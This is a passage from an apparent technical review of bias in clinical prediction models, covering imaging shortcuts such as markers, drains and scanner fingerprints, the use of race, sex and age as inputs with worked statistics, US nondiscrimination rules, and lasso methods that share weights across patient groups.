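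With the raw codes as features, the AUC of a random forest fell by up to 0.29, even though the researchers retrained it every year on all the earlier data. The model had been trained to use item 211, a heart-rate code that was empty for every patient after the software changed. When clinical experts grouped the 181 raw codes into 68 concepts, so that both heart-rate codes became one feature, the largest fall was 0.06 for the random forest and shrank from 0.13 to 0.01 for logistic regression. Most of the damage came from features that depended on the software, not from changes in the patients.

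The usual way of testing, which shuffles all the years together, would have hidden this. When Nestor and colleagues tested the random forest that way with raw codes, its AUC was 0.82, because the training data included examples from both systems. Its AUC averaged 0.76 when each test year came after the training years. Nestor and colleagues also found that results for smaller subgroups were more variable and carried over to later years less well.

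Lasko and colleagues doubt that it is always wise to remove every feature whose link with the outcome varies between sites. They see no reason for a model to ignore who ordered a scan and why, if it can infer this, since a radiologist wants the same information. If most clinical features vary in this way, removing them all could ruin a model's accuracy. Their argument is strongest for a model that a hospital trains on its own data and updates when practice changes. It is weaker for a model that a vendor trains in three hospitals and sells to a hundred, because nobody has checked that an order means the same thing in all of them.

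### Markers, drains and rulers in images

Hospital staff often place a small marker in the field of view of an X-ray, and its style can differ between hospitals. The marker occupies few pixels, but a deep network can learn to recognise it. Suppose a training set combines equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and 30% of the first hospital's images show pneumonia, compared with 5% of the second's. A model that used only the marker would have an AUC of 0.72 on a random test set from both hospitals, but 0.5 within either hospital.

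Chest drains have a different effect, because they do indicate disease, but only after treatment has begun. A drain is a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest, so many images labelled with a collapsed lung show a patient who is already being treated. Suppose 60% of the images with this label contain a drain, and a model detects 95% of the cases with a drain but only half of those without one. Its overall detection rate is 77%, but its rate for the patients who still need a diagnosis is 50%.

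Skin images also contain traces of care. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that learned to associate doctors' ink marks with malignant lesions and gave 40% more false positives when marks were present. Rulers can have the same effect, because cancer clinics often photograph a lesion next to one to track its growth.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT to look for traces of care or equipment in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) measures two properties of each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. Utility is how strongly the attribute is associated with the diagnosis, and detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from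 the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high, because a model cannot use an attribute it cannot infer from the image and gains nothing from one that does not help predict the diagnosis.

They applied the method to 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
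| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height and width of an image have nothing to do with cancer, but they can reveal the camera or the clinic. They remained detectable even after Drenkow and colleagues resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial, fully detectable attribute and varied its utility. When its utility matched that of the year or the image size, a model that relied on it could lose about 0.2 of AUC if the association disappeared. This is a worst case, and the audit does not show that any particular model uses the shortcut. The audit also covers only recorded attributes, so it would miss a ruler that appears in an image but not in the metadata.

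The same method works on tabular data. In data on 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a value was missing, such as a temperature reading. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable, and both record treatment as well as illness.

### Scanner signatures

Two scanners of the same make and model can leave different traces in their images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light, which reveals blood content and oxygen levels. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four devices of one model. They found differences in laser energy, sensor noise and the probe membrane, as well as streaks from broken sensors.

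They then studied calf images of 295 people from two of the devices. About half had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. Correcting the known faults removed most of the visible differences, but a network could still identify an image's device with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 when given patches of only 3 by 3 millimetres at several wavelengths. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

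The next experiment varied the correlation between device and disease in the training data. The researchers measured it with the phi coefficient, a correlation measure for two yes/no variables. If both devices have the same number of images and half of all the patients are ill, a phi of 0.5 means that 75% of the patients on one device are ill and 25% on the other. The device alone then predicts the disease with an AUC of 0.75, almost as well as the network could from the tissue.

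A classifier trained at this level did well only when the test images had the same link between device and disease, or a stronger one. Its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and reversed. It also called too many patients ill on one device and too many healthy on the other. Some bias appeared even at a phi of 0.25 (62.5% ill on one device and 37.5% on the other). A multi-hospital study could easily have a phi that high if one hospital treats sicker patients. With a perfect link, the classifier relied on the device alone, and maps of the image areas that influenced it highlighted an arc of noise and pixels above the skin.

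Training on data with no link between device and disease removed the bias. Bender and colleagues balanced the data by discarding images, which leaves less to learn from. The two devices in the disease experiment were different versions of the same model, so the differences between identical machines may be smaller. The researchers also suggest that sensor wear over several years could have a similar effect on a single machine, especially if a study scans its healthy volunteers first and its patients later.

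### Race, sex and age in images

A scan can reveal a person's sex through breast tissue, which lowers the quality of the signal in a chest X-ray, and age through thinner bones and hardened arteries. Race is less obvious, but some studies report differences that human experts cannot see. In *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models*, Huti, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether hand-crafted features also carry information about race, using 529 radiomics features from magnetic resonance scans of breast cancer patients at Duke Hospital in the United States. A random forest trained and tested on equal numbers of Black and White women identified race correctly in 61% to 63% of cases, depending on the set of features. The signal is weak but real, since 61% is about three standard errors above guessing in a test set of 200 women. The scanner's manufacturer is unlikely to explain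 it, because similar shares of Black and White patients were scanned on each make.

It is less clear whether this information harmed anyone. Huti and colleagues also trained forests to predict whether a tumour was luminal A, a common subtype that usually responds to hormones. Forests trained on women of both races, about three quarters of them White, were 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate in White women. But 68% of the White women and only 53% of the Black women had luminal A tumours, so a rule that called every tumour luminal A would be 15 points more accurate in White women without using race. The forests were 62% to 68% accurate in White women, no better than that rule. Huti and colleagues do not report AUC by race, which would depend less on the mix of tumours, and they say that the cause of the gap has not been established.

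Demographic information in an image is not enough to cause harm. In the skin images, skin colour was moderately detectable but had a utility of 0.000, so using it would not help a network. In the photoacoustic study, the early layers of networks trained on balanced data still encoded which device had been used, but the networks made similar errors on both devices.

A model is likely to cause harm when a group's disease rate in the training data is wrong or differs from the rate where hospitals use the model. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients in each of two groups, but doctors have recorded only half the cases in group B. A network that can recognise group B from the image will learn to predict a lower risk for it. A patient whose scan would give a 10% risk in group A gets about 5% in group B and may fall below the threshold for further tests. If the disease is actually half as common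 in group B, the same adjustment is correct, and a network without it would overstate the group's risk, just as the race-blind colorectal model overstated the risk of white participants. Developers cannot tell which case applies from the images or from a test set whose labels came from the same doctors. The same problem arises when race is an explicit input, but then the developer can at least see its weight.

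A network can also treat groups differently without recognising race or sex. Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 passages from medical notes, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the note's clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But every obstetrics and gynaecology patient in the data was female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Even with race and sex deleted from the notes, a model that had learned only to recognise the specialty would still give these patients different scores.

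## Race, sex and age as inputs

A group attribute is a label, such as race, sex or age band, that developers give a model as an input. Most models for tabular data receive a patient's age and sex this way, while a network may infer them from a scan. Both are standard inputs and cause little dispute. Race is contested, partly because it is a social category and partly because researchers disagree about how to judge whether including it helps.

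### What a label changes

In a logistic regression with one feature x and one label G, which is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the model is

log-odds of the outcome = a + b·x + c·G + d·G·x.

The term c raises or lowers the group's baseline risk. In Zink and colleagues' colorectal cancer model, the race label multiplied the odds by 1.38, which turns a 1% risk into 1.4% and a 30% risk into 37%. The last term, an interaction, gives x a weight of b outside the group and b + d inside it. If developers include the label but leave out the interaction, x has the same weight for everyone, as in the blood test example.

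Boosted trees and neural networks can learn interactions between inputs even if the developer doesn't specify them. A tree can split patients by sex and then use a different cut-off for a blood test in each branch.

Group labels such as sex and age can also cause a model to make errors when the effect of one label depends on another. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2023) constructs an example with 101 patients in four groups. A linear classifier without these labels classifies everyone as healthy. A second classifier has one label for sex and one for age.

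| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors without labels | Errors with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

To classify young men and older women correctly, the classifier has to add risk for being young and for being female. Young women get both additions, so it calls all of them ill. Using age and sex as inputs halves the total number of errors but makes every prediction for young women wrong. A separate label for each of the four combinations of age and sex would remove all the errors.

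### Two tests for a label

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for models that use group attributes. First, each group's error should be no higher than in a model trained without those attributes. Second, no group should get more accurate predictions by reporting another group's attributes. Both conditions concern a group's average error, so a model can meet both and still make worse predictions for some individuals.

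Their main example is a logistic regression that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the throat repeatedly closes during sleep. The table gives the model's training error with and without labels for sex and age.

| Group | Patients | Error without labels | Error with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
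| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The labels improve the overall figure but make predictions worse for men under 30 and women over 60. The differences are small, amounting to about ten people overall and about three women over 60. If the two models disagreed on 10% of women over 60, a study would need about 1,200 women in that age group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

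Results on held-out patients are a stronger argument against using the labels. Adding the labels raised the overall error for these patients by 1.0 percentage point, to 34.2%. No group's error fell, and one group's rose by 9.6 points.

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the same comparison on six clinical datasets, most of them from intensive care or cardiology. With a logistic regression and simple labels, they report a statistically significant rise in error for at least one group on four of the six. That count is rough, because their results table shows such harm on five datasets and, for sleep apnoea, lists six gains and four harms among only six groups. They used a 10% significance level, and each dataset had four or six groups. Without a correction for multiple tests, labels that made no difference would appear to harm some group in 34% to 47% of datasets, if the tests were independent.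 Four out of six is only somewhat more than chance would typically produce.

A model's overall error can stay the same while its error for particular groups changes a lot. In data on 7,797 intensive care patients, with HIV status and age as the group labels, the overall error stayed at 18.9%, but one group's error fell by 16.4 percentage points and another's rose by 12.2.

None of the ways of adding group labels avoided harm on every dataset. In one set of intensive care records, adding labels for sex and age made predictions worse for older men. Using one label for each combination of sex and age instead removed that harm but made predictions worse for older women.

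A group label also cannot make up for a feature that selection has removed. In another constructed example, a model may use only one of two diagnostic tests, along with a label for group A or B. Without the label, it makes 20 errors in each group. With the label, it makes 25 errors in total using the first test and 30 using the second, so a developer who compares totals picks the first. Group A still has 20 errors, although the second test would have cut them to 10. Using the second test for A and the first for B would have left 15 errors in total.

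### Race and sex in a kidney injury model

Suriyakumar and colleagues also examined a model that uses race as an input to predict death in intensive care for patients with acute kidney injury who need continuous dialysis. The data include 78 features for 2,066 patients, 51.1% of whom died. The group labels were sex and race, with race recorded as White, Black or other.

Adding the labels lowered the overall test error by 1.4 points, to 27.1%, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. The researchers report both increases as significant harms. The error for men in the "other" category would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race.

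The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. In both the 2022 preprint and the published paper, the range of changes across groups is 5.2 points worse to 6.8 points better in the text but 2.7 points worse to 8.1 points better in the table. The test set had only about 410 patients, divided among six groups. The comparison model left out sex as well as race, so the experiment cannot show which label caused the harm.

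The proposed remedy is to give the harmed groups the predictions of the model without group labels. This can help only if the groups' errors follow the same pattern in future patients, and a developer who picks the best model for each group on a small test set will overstate the benefit. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that race belongs in a clinical model only where there is evidence that it helps. They also want hospitals to keep collecting data on race, because measuring a model's errors by race requires it.

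### The case for leaving race out

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main objections to using race as a predictor, although its own results favour keeping race in one model. Race is a social category, and its links with health reflect unequal conditions and care. Using race as a predictor can make it look like a biological cause, and also means judging a patient by the average of a group.

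Race is a crude proxy for biology, even where biology does differ between groups. For example, correcting HbA1c for all Black men in Britain would be wrong for the six in seven who do not carry a G6PD variant. Testing for G6PD deficiency would identify the patients who need the correction.

Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that race can act as a "smoke screen". When a model attributes a higher death rate to race, a hospital has no reason to look for the cause, which may be something it could change, such as late referral.

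The best-known past correction for race was in the estimate of kidney function. Doctors use the level of creatinine to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 gave Black patients a result 15.9% higher than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got 21, just above the level of 20 at which American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant.

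Critics argue that corrections like this one rest on weak data. In 2020, the physicians Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones urged colleagues to check whether robust statistical evidence supports each correction. The evidence on kidneys is mixed. Khor and colleagues cite research in which dropping race from the equation made it underestimate kidney function in Black patients relative to White patients. They also cite cases where researchers replaced race with other factors and lost no accuracy in any group. One such replacement for kidney function is a second blood marker, cystatin C.

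### The case for keeping it

Khor and colleagues tested the effect of leaving race out of a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return after surgery. Doctors could use such a model to decide how closely to follow each patient. The study covered 4,230 Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California who had surgery between 2008 and 2013. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

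One model left out race and ethnicity. A second included them, along with an interaction that let the effect of cancer stage differ by group. Both had an overall AUC of 0.75. The clearest improvement was in calibration for Black patients. Their calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread as widely as the true risks, was 1.51 in the first model (95% interval 1.08 to 1.93) and 1.09 in the second (0.76 to 1.45). The first model overstated the risk of low-risk Black patients and understated that of high-risk ones.

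The next table compares the two models when doctors closely follow every patient with a predicted recurrence risk above 5%. False alarms are given as the share of patients without a recurrence who were above that threshold.

| Group | Missed recurrences, without race | Missed recurrences, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
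| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

At the observed recurrence rates, including race in the model led to about ten fewer missed recurrences among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients combined and about ten more among White patients, so the total stayed about the same. Khor and colleagues count this more equal distribution as a gain in fairness.

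Once false alarms are counted, including race helped in some groups and hurt in others. A 5% threshold implies that a missed recurrence is as bad as 19 false alarms (95 divided by 5). Among Black patients, the model with race caught about one more recurrence but raised about 47 more false alarms, so it did worse overall. Net benefit weighs the two kinds of error in this way and is given here as a percentage of the best achievable score. Including race raised it from 65.7 to 67.5 in Asian patients and from 65.2 to 66.2 in Hispanic patients, but lowered it from 72.5 to 70.9 in Black patients and from 62.7 to 60.4 in White patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have scored 67.5, better than either model.

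Khor and colleagues also report that including race narrowed the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups from 0.073 to 0.047. The gap narrowed because the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76 in Black patients, the group with the highest AUC, while no group's AUC rose. Khor and colleagues warn that a fairness measure can favour a model that does equally badly for everyone.

Two other models let race change the weight of every feature, and both had a lower overall AUC of 0.73. The researchers think the smaller groups had too few patients for models this flexible. The cohort comes from a single insurer, and the researchers identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care, which may contain errors that differ by group.

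The study is good evidence that leaving race out does not make a model treat groups alike, since the model without race missed recurrences in Hispanic patients almost four times as often as in White patients. Khor and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over including race to two ideas of fairness. One is that patients with the same clinical features should get the same care, which favours leaving race out. The other is that groups with worse outcomes should get more resources, which favours including race if other variables cannot account for the difference.

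### Counting changed decisions

A more accurate risk estimate helps a patient only if it changes what a doctor does. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often including race changes a recommendation and what the change is worth.

The researchers used three established American models that include race to predict the risk of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They applied the first two to a national health survey and the third to participants in a lung screening trial, reweighted to match the US population. To get a prediction without race, they calculated each person's risk four times, as if the person were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, with everything else unchanged. They then averaged the four results, weighting each by that group's share of people with the same other risk factors.

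The resulting predictions were clearly miscalibrated. They understated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people, and overstated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people and of lung cancer for Hispanic people. Predictions for White people barely changed.

To value a decision, Coots and colleagues set the benefit of intervening for a person with the disease at 1 and the cost of any intervention at c. Intervening for someone with risk r is then worth

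r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × (−c) = r − c.

The best rule is to intervene when a patient's risk, r, exceeds the cost of intervening, c, so the threshold in a medical guideline implies a value for c. For a patient exactly at the threshold, the expected benefit of the intervention equals its cost.

| Disease | Intervention | Threshold | Same recommendation with and without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Added by using race |
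|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Statin | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | Preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT screening | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains are small because few people cross the threshold, and those who do are close to it. For heart disease, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 divided among the 2% of people whose recommendation changes is about 0.01 each, so their risk was on average about one percentage point from the threshold. For breast cancer, the average distance is less than 0.2 percentage points.

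Across 100 million adults, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 is worth as much as treating 20,000 people who would otherwise develop heart disease, with no downside to the treatment. The gains went mainly to minority groups, although no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any disease.

The share of decisions that change depends on where the threshold falls. In the colorectal study, many patients have predicted risks close to the 5% cut-off. The study's rates imply that including race raised the share of Asian patients above the cut-off from about 68% to 84%, so at least 16% of Asian patients would have received a different recommendation.

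### When treatment is scarce

The result changes when capacity sets the threshold. Suppose a health system can give statins only to people with a risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter in the data. Someone at 12% whom the model wrongly passes over loses 4.5 points of benefit (12 minus 7.5), whereas someone at 7.5% loses none. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would raise the benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 without it. The model would give higher-risk Black patients priority over lower-risk patients in other groups.

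Rationing of this kind does occur. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states used algorithms that included race to allocate scarce treatments.

### If the labels in the data are wrong

All these gains depend on the assumption that the model with race gives the correct risk. Under that assumption, using race can never reduce net benefit, so the study measures the potential benefit of using race without testing whether it occurs. The colorectal study checked its predictions against real outcomes and found that overall net benefit was slightly lower with race in the model (64.6) than without it (65.4).

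If doctors miss more cases in one racial group, a model that uses race underestimates that group's risk. Suppose a model with race estimates a 5% risk of heart disease for patients whose true risk is 10%, and advises against a statin, while a model without race estimates 8% and recommends one. A calculation that assumes the model with race is accurate would show a gain of 2.5 points for each such patient, when the patient has lost 2.5 points. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a model with race could make matters worse in these circumstances.

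Averaging over an existing model may also overstate the harm of leaving race out, because developers who build a new model without race can add other inputs that carry some of the same information.

The case for including race is strongest where treatment is scarce, the outcome labels are reliable, and there are enough patients in each group to test the model for harm. Where treatment is not scarce and doctors and patients choose it together, including race or leaving it out affects few decisions, and concerns about stigma or weak data may reasonably count for more.

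### Equations without race

American medicine has been removing race from some of its most widely used equations. Coots and colleagues report that an equation without race has largely replaced the older ones for kidney function. The American Heart Association has released PREVENT, a set of equations that predict heart attacks, strokes and heart failure without using race, and researchers have published calculators without race for vaginal birth after a caesarean and for urinary tract infection in children.

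The removal of race has not extended to age or sex. The new kidney equation uses both, and PREVENT has separate equations for women and men. One reason is that age and sex often have a strong and consistent link with risk. The sleep apnoea example shows that including them can also make predictions worse for a group, so the tests of Suriyakumar and colleagues are useful for age and sex too.

### US rules on inputs

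US federal law does not ban race, sex or age as inputs. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to tools that support decisions about patient care, and AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the text. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics. According to HHS, the US health department, they must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

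According to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, the rule covers paper scores as well as software, but not tools for scheduling or staffing. The guide adds that HHS does not say how often an organisation must check a tool.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it does not cover models that leave out these characteristics, such as the race-blind colorectal model that understated Black participants' risk. The general ban on discrimination still covers such models, but the identification step would not prompt a hospital to examine them.

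Hospitals worried that the rule would go too far in the other direction, and the American Hospital Association asked HHS to make sure that the rule supported appropriate uses of race in clinical decisions. However, according to the National Law Review, the department's civil rights office warned that adjusting a tool's output by race may contribute to discrimination and poorer health.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the rest of the rule remains in force, including the section on decision tools.

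A separate change in July 2026 may affect claims about race. HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557's ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI, so courts may have to decide whether a model that unintentionally harms one race breaks the 2024 rule.

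The July change also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race in order to make their benefits more widely available. The removal could make hospitals more cautious about using race to ration treatment, the setting where Coots and colleagues found the largest gains.

### Disclosure of a model's inputs

Hospitals can identify a model's inputs only if its maker discloses them. A federal rule introduced in 2023 and in force since the start of 2025 requires developers of certified health software to supply an "AI model card" with predictive tools, which the California Attorney General (2026) compares to a nutrition label. The card must show whether the model uses race, ethnicity, sex or date of birth.

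The federal health technology office, ASTP/ONC, proposes in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove the requirement for these cards, as part of a plan to drop 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office says the cards have not been shown to be clinically useful.

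The public comment period closed on February 27, 2026. In late August, ASTP/ONC still listed the plan as a proposed rule, so the disclosure requirement remained in place. If the office adopts the plan, hospitals would still have to make reasonable efforts to find the tools that use race, sex or age, but the certification rules would no longer require software makers to tell them which tools do.

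## Fitting different weights for different groups

Adding a group label to a model gives each group its own baseline risk but leaves the weights on the other features the same for everyone. Developers who want those weights to differ too can choose how much of the model the groups share. They can keep most weights shared by adding a few interaction terms to a pooled model, as Zink and colleagues did for race and family history. They can also use partial sharing, which lets every weight differ between groups but penalises the differences. Or they can train a separate model for each group, which shares nothing.

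### When a separate weight is worth its cost

A pooled model uses all the patients to estimate each weight, but what it estimates is an average of the groups' weights. A separate model estimates the right weight from fewer patients. Take a regression on one feature with a variance of 1, in which each group has its own baseline. Separate weights give more accurate predictions on average when

|bA − bB| > σ × √(1/nA + 1/nB),

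where bA and bB are the true weights in the two groups, nA and nB are the numbers of patients, and σ² is the variance in the outcome that even the best model cannot predict. The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two estimated weights. The condition is the same for both groups.

In the earlier example with 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, the threshold is about 0.1. The weights on x1 differ by 0.3 and those on x2 by 0.5, so separate weights are better for both features. If the weights on another feature differed by only 0.05, pooling would be better for both groups, even though the pooled weight would be slightly wrong for each.

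Fitting a separate model for each group means estimating every weight from a smaller sample, even the weights that do not differ between groups. In group B, the correlation of 0.5 between x2 and the outcome is about five standard errors from zero, so a separate model would easily detect it. A correlation of 0.15 would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero and would pass a significance test about one time in three. In all 1,000 patients, the same correlation would be almost five standard errors from zero.

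Interaction terms add parameters only for the features that developers pick, but they have to pick the right ones. A test would easily detect that the weight on x2 differs between the groups, but developers who first select features in the pooled data will have dropped x2 before they run it.

### The data shared lasso

Gross and Tibshirani (2016), in *Data Shared Lasso*, proposed a method that covers the whole range between one model for everyone and one model per group. It writes the weights for group k as a common part β plus a departure Δₖ. Craig, Pilanci and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining and the Lasso*, give the quantity that the method minimises, which in simplified notation is

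½ × Σ (y − x·(β + Δₖ))² + λ × (|β| + Σ rₖ|Δₖ|).

The first sum runs over patients and measures how far the predictions are from the outcomes. Here y is the patient's outcome, x the patient's features and k the patient's group. The term |β| is the usual lasso penalty on the common weights. The last sum runs over groups and penalises departures from the common weights in the same way, so a group gets its own weight on a feature only if its patients provide enough evidence for one.

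The number rₖ sets how heavily the model penalizes group k's departures relative to the common weights. If it is very large, all departures are zero and the result is a pooled lasso. If it is very small, the common part disappears and each group gets its own lasso. When K groups have the same r, the common part disappears below r = 1/K. A weight w that all the groups share adds w to the penalty as a common weight but K × r × w as K separate departures, so the departures add less when r is below 1/K. Ollier and Viallon published this result in 2014, and *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) uses it to set its penalties.

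*Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019) points out that the method runs on ordinary lasso software. For each group, the developer adds a copy of every feature column, with the real values for that group's patients and zeros for everyone else. Dividing each copy by rₖ applies the right penalty. The method also avoids the arbitrary choice of a reference group that interaction terms require. With interaction terms, the penalty applies to the other groups' differences from the reference group, so changing the reference can change which features are selected.

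The two-group example shows what sharing adds once it includes a third feature, x3, which has a correlation of 0.15 with the outcome in both groups and none with x1 or x2. The pooled lasso keeps its penalty of 0.1. Chance correlations are larger in smaller samples, so lassos fitted to each group alone need penalties of 0.105 in A and 0.316 in B to screen out noise as strictly as the pooled lasso does. Setting rₖ to the square root of group k's share of the patients has the same effect in the data shared lasso. The table again ignores sampling error.

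| Model | Weights on x1, x2, x3 in A | Weights on x1, x2, x3 in B | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled lasso | 0.17, 0, 0.05 | 0.17, 0, 0.05 | 0.914 | 1.016 |
| Separate lassos | 0.19, 0, 0.04 | 0, 0.18, 0 | 0.910 | 0.850 |
| Data shared lasso | 0.19, 0, 0.05 | 0, 0.18, 0.05 | 0.909 | 0.838 |
| Best model for each group | 0.30, 0, 0.15 | 0, 0.50, 0.15 | 0.888 | 0.728 |

The pooled lasso drops x2, and the separate lasso for group B drops x3. The data shared lasso keeps both, because group B's patients provide enough evidence for x2 and all 1,000 patients together provide enough for x3. Most of the remaining error in group B comes from shrinkage, since the weight on x2 is 0.18 instead of 0.50. Refitting the chosen features without a penalty would remove much of this error.

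### Other ways to share

Dondelinger and Mukherjee (2018), in *The joint lasso*, leave out the common part and penalise the differences between each pair of groups. For groups k and k′, the extra penalty is

γ × τ × |βₖ − βₖ′|²,

where γ sets the overall amount of sharing and τ can be larger for pairs that the developer expects to be similar. Squaring the differences pulls the weights together without making them equal. A version that uses absolute differences can make them exactly equal. The method also divides each group's error by its number of patients, so a large group does not outweigh a small one.

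In *A Pliable Lasso* (2017), Tibshirani and Friedman let each weight vary with other variables, such as sex, age or time. The weight on a feature becomes b + t·z, where z holds those variables and most entries of t are zero. Developers can enter age in years instead of dividing patients into age bands.

Craig and colleagues' own method, the pretrained lasso, first fits a lasso to everyone. It then fits one to each group, starting from the first model's predictions and applying a higher penalty to features that model left out. A setting called α runs from 0, which nearly reproduces the overall model, to 1, which gives separate models. The method helps when groups share features but differ in the size of the weights. It is less suitable for a feature like x2, which the overall model drops. At α = 0.5, the penalty on x2 in group B would double to 0.63, and the method would drop x2 there too.

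### Partial sharing in patient data

Dondelinger and Mukherjee used clinical data and 20,000 genetic variants to predict how fast memory and thinking would decline over 24 months in 767 people, divided into four groups from cognitively normal to Alzheimer's disease. The joint lasso had a lower error than the pooled model, with the largest gain in the Alzheimer's group. Separate models did so badly that the researchers left them off the chart. The three methods ranked the same in 2,393 patients with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the joint lasso's gain over pooling was modest. Those data had only 615 features, which leaves less room for improvement from sharing information across groups.

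In a third test, on about 500 cancer cell lines, the squared version matched or beat pooling for most of 24 drugs, and the absolute version mostly matched it. Dondelinger and Mukherjee conclude that pooling may still be better when samples are small and the groups differ only slightly. They also acknowledge that selecting the genetic variants in advance biased their error estimates for Alzheimer's disease, though every method used the same variants.

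Craig and colleagues applied the pretrained lasso to 714 patients with one of three cancers, using gene activity to predict how long each patient would remain free of disease. They measured accuracy by the C-index, a version of the AUC for predicting the time until an event.

| Cancer | Patients | Pooled lasso | Separate lassos | Pretrained lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
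| Prostate | 384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stomach | 258 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| All together | 714 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The gain in pancreatic cancer is large but was measured on about 14 test patients. Craig and colleagues also seem to have chosen the 2,000 genes before setting test patients aside, which would inflate the measured performance of all three methods.

The pooled lasso has a C-index of 0.62 across all patients but does no better than guessing within any one cancer, so it had mostly learned which cancers return sooner. An overall AUC or C-index therefore cannot show whether a pooled or a separate model is better for a given group. That comparison requires testing both models on the same patients from that group.

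### Chronic sinusitis and other separate models

Chang and colleagues made this comparison for chronic sinusitis. They trained six boosted-tree models, one for each sex in each of three age bands, and one global model on all 17,560 people. The table gives each model's AUC within each group.

| Group | People | Global model | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18 to 40 | 1,295 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
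| Women 40 to 60 | 4,089 | 0.794 | 0.822 |
| Women over 60 | 7,135 | 0.841 | 0.855 |
| Men 18 to 40 | 291 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| Men 40 to 60 | 1,184 | 0.811 | 0.823 |
| Men over 60 | 3,566 | 0.829 | 0.844 |

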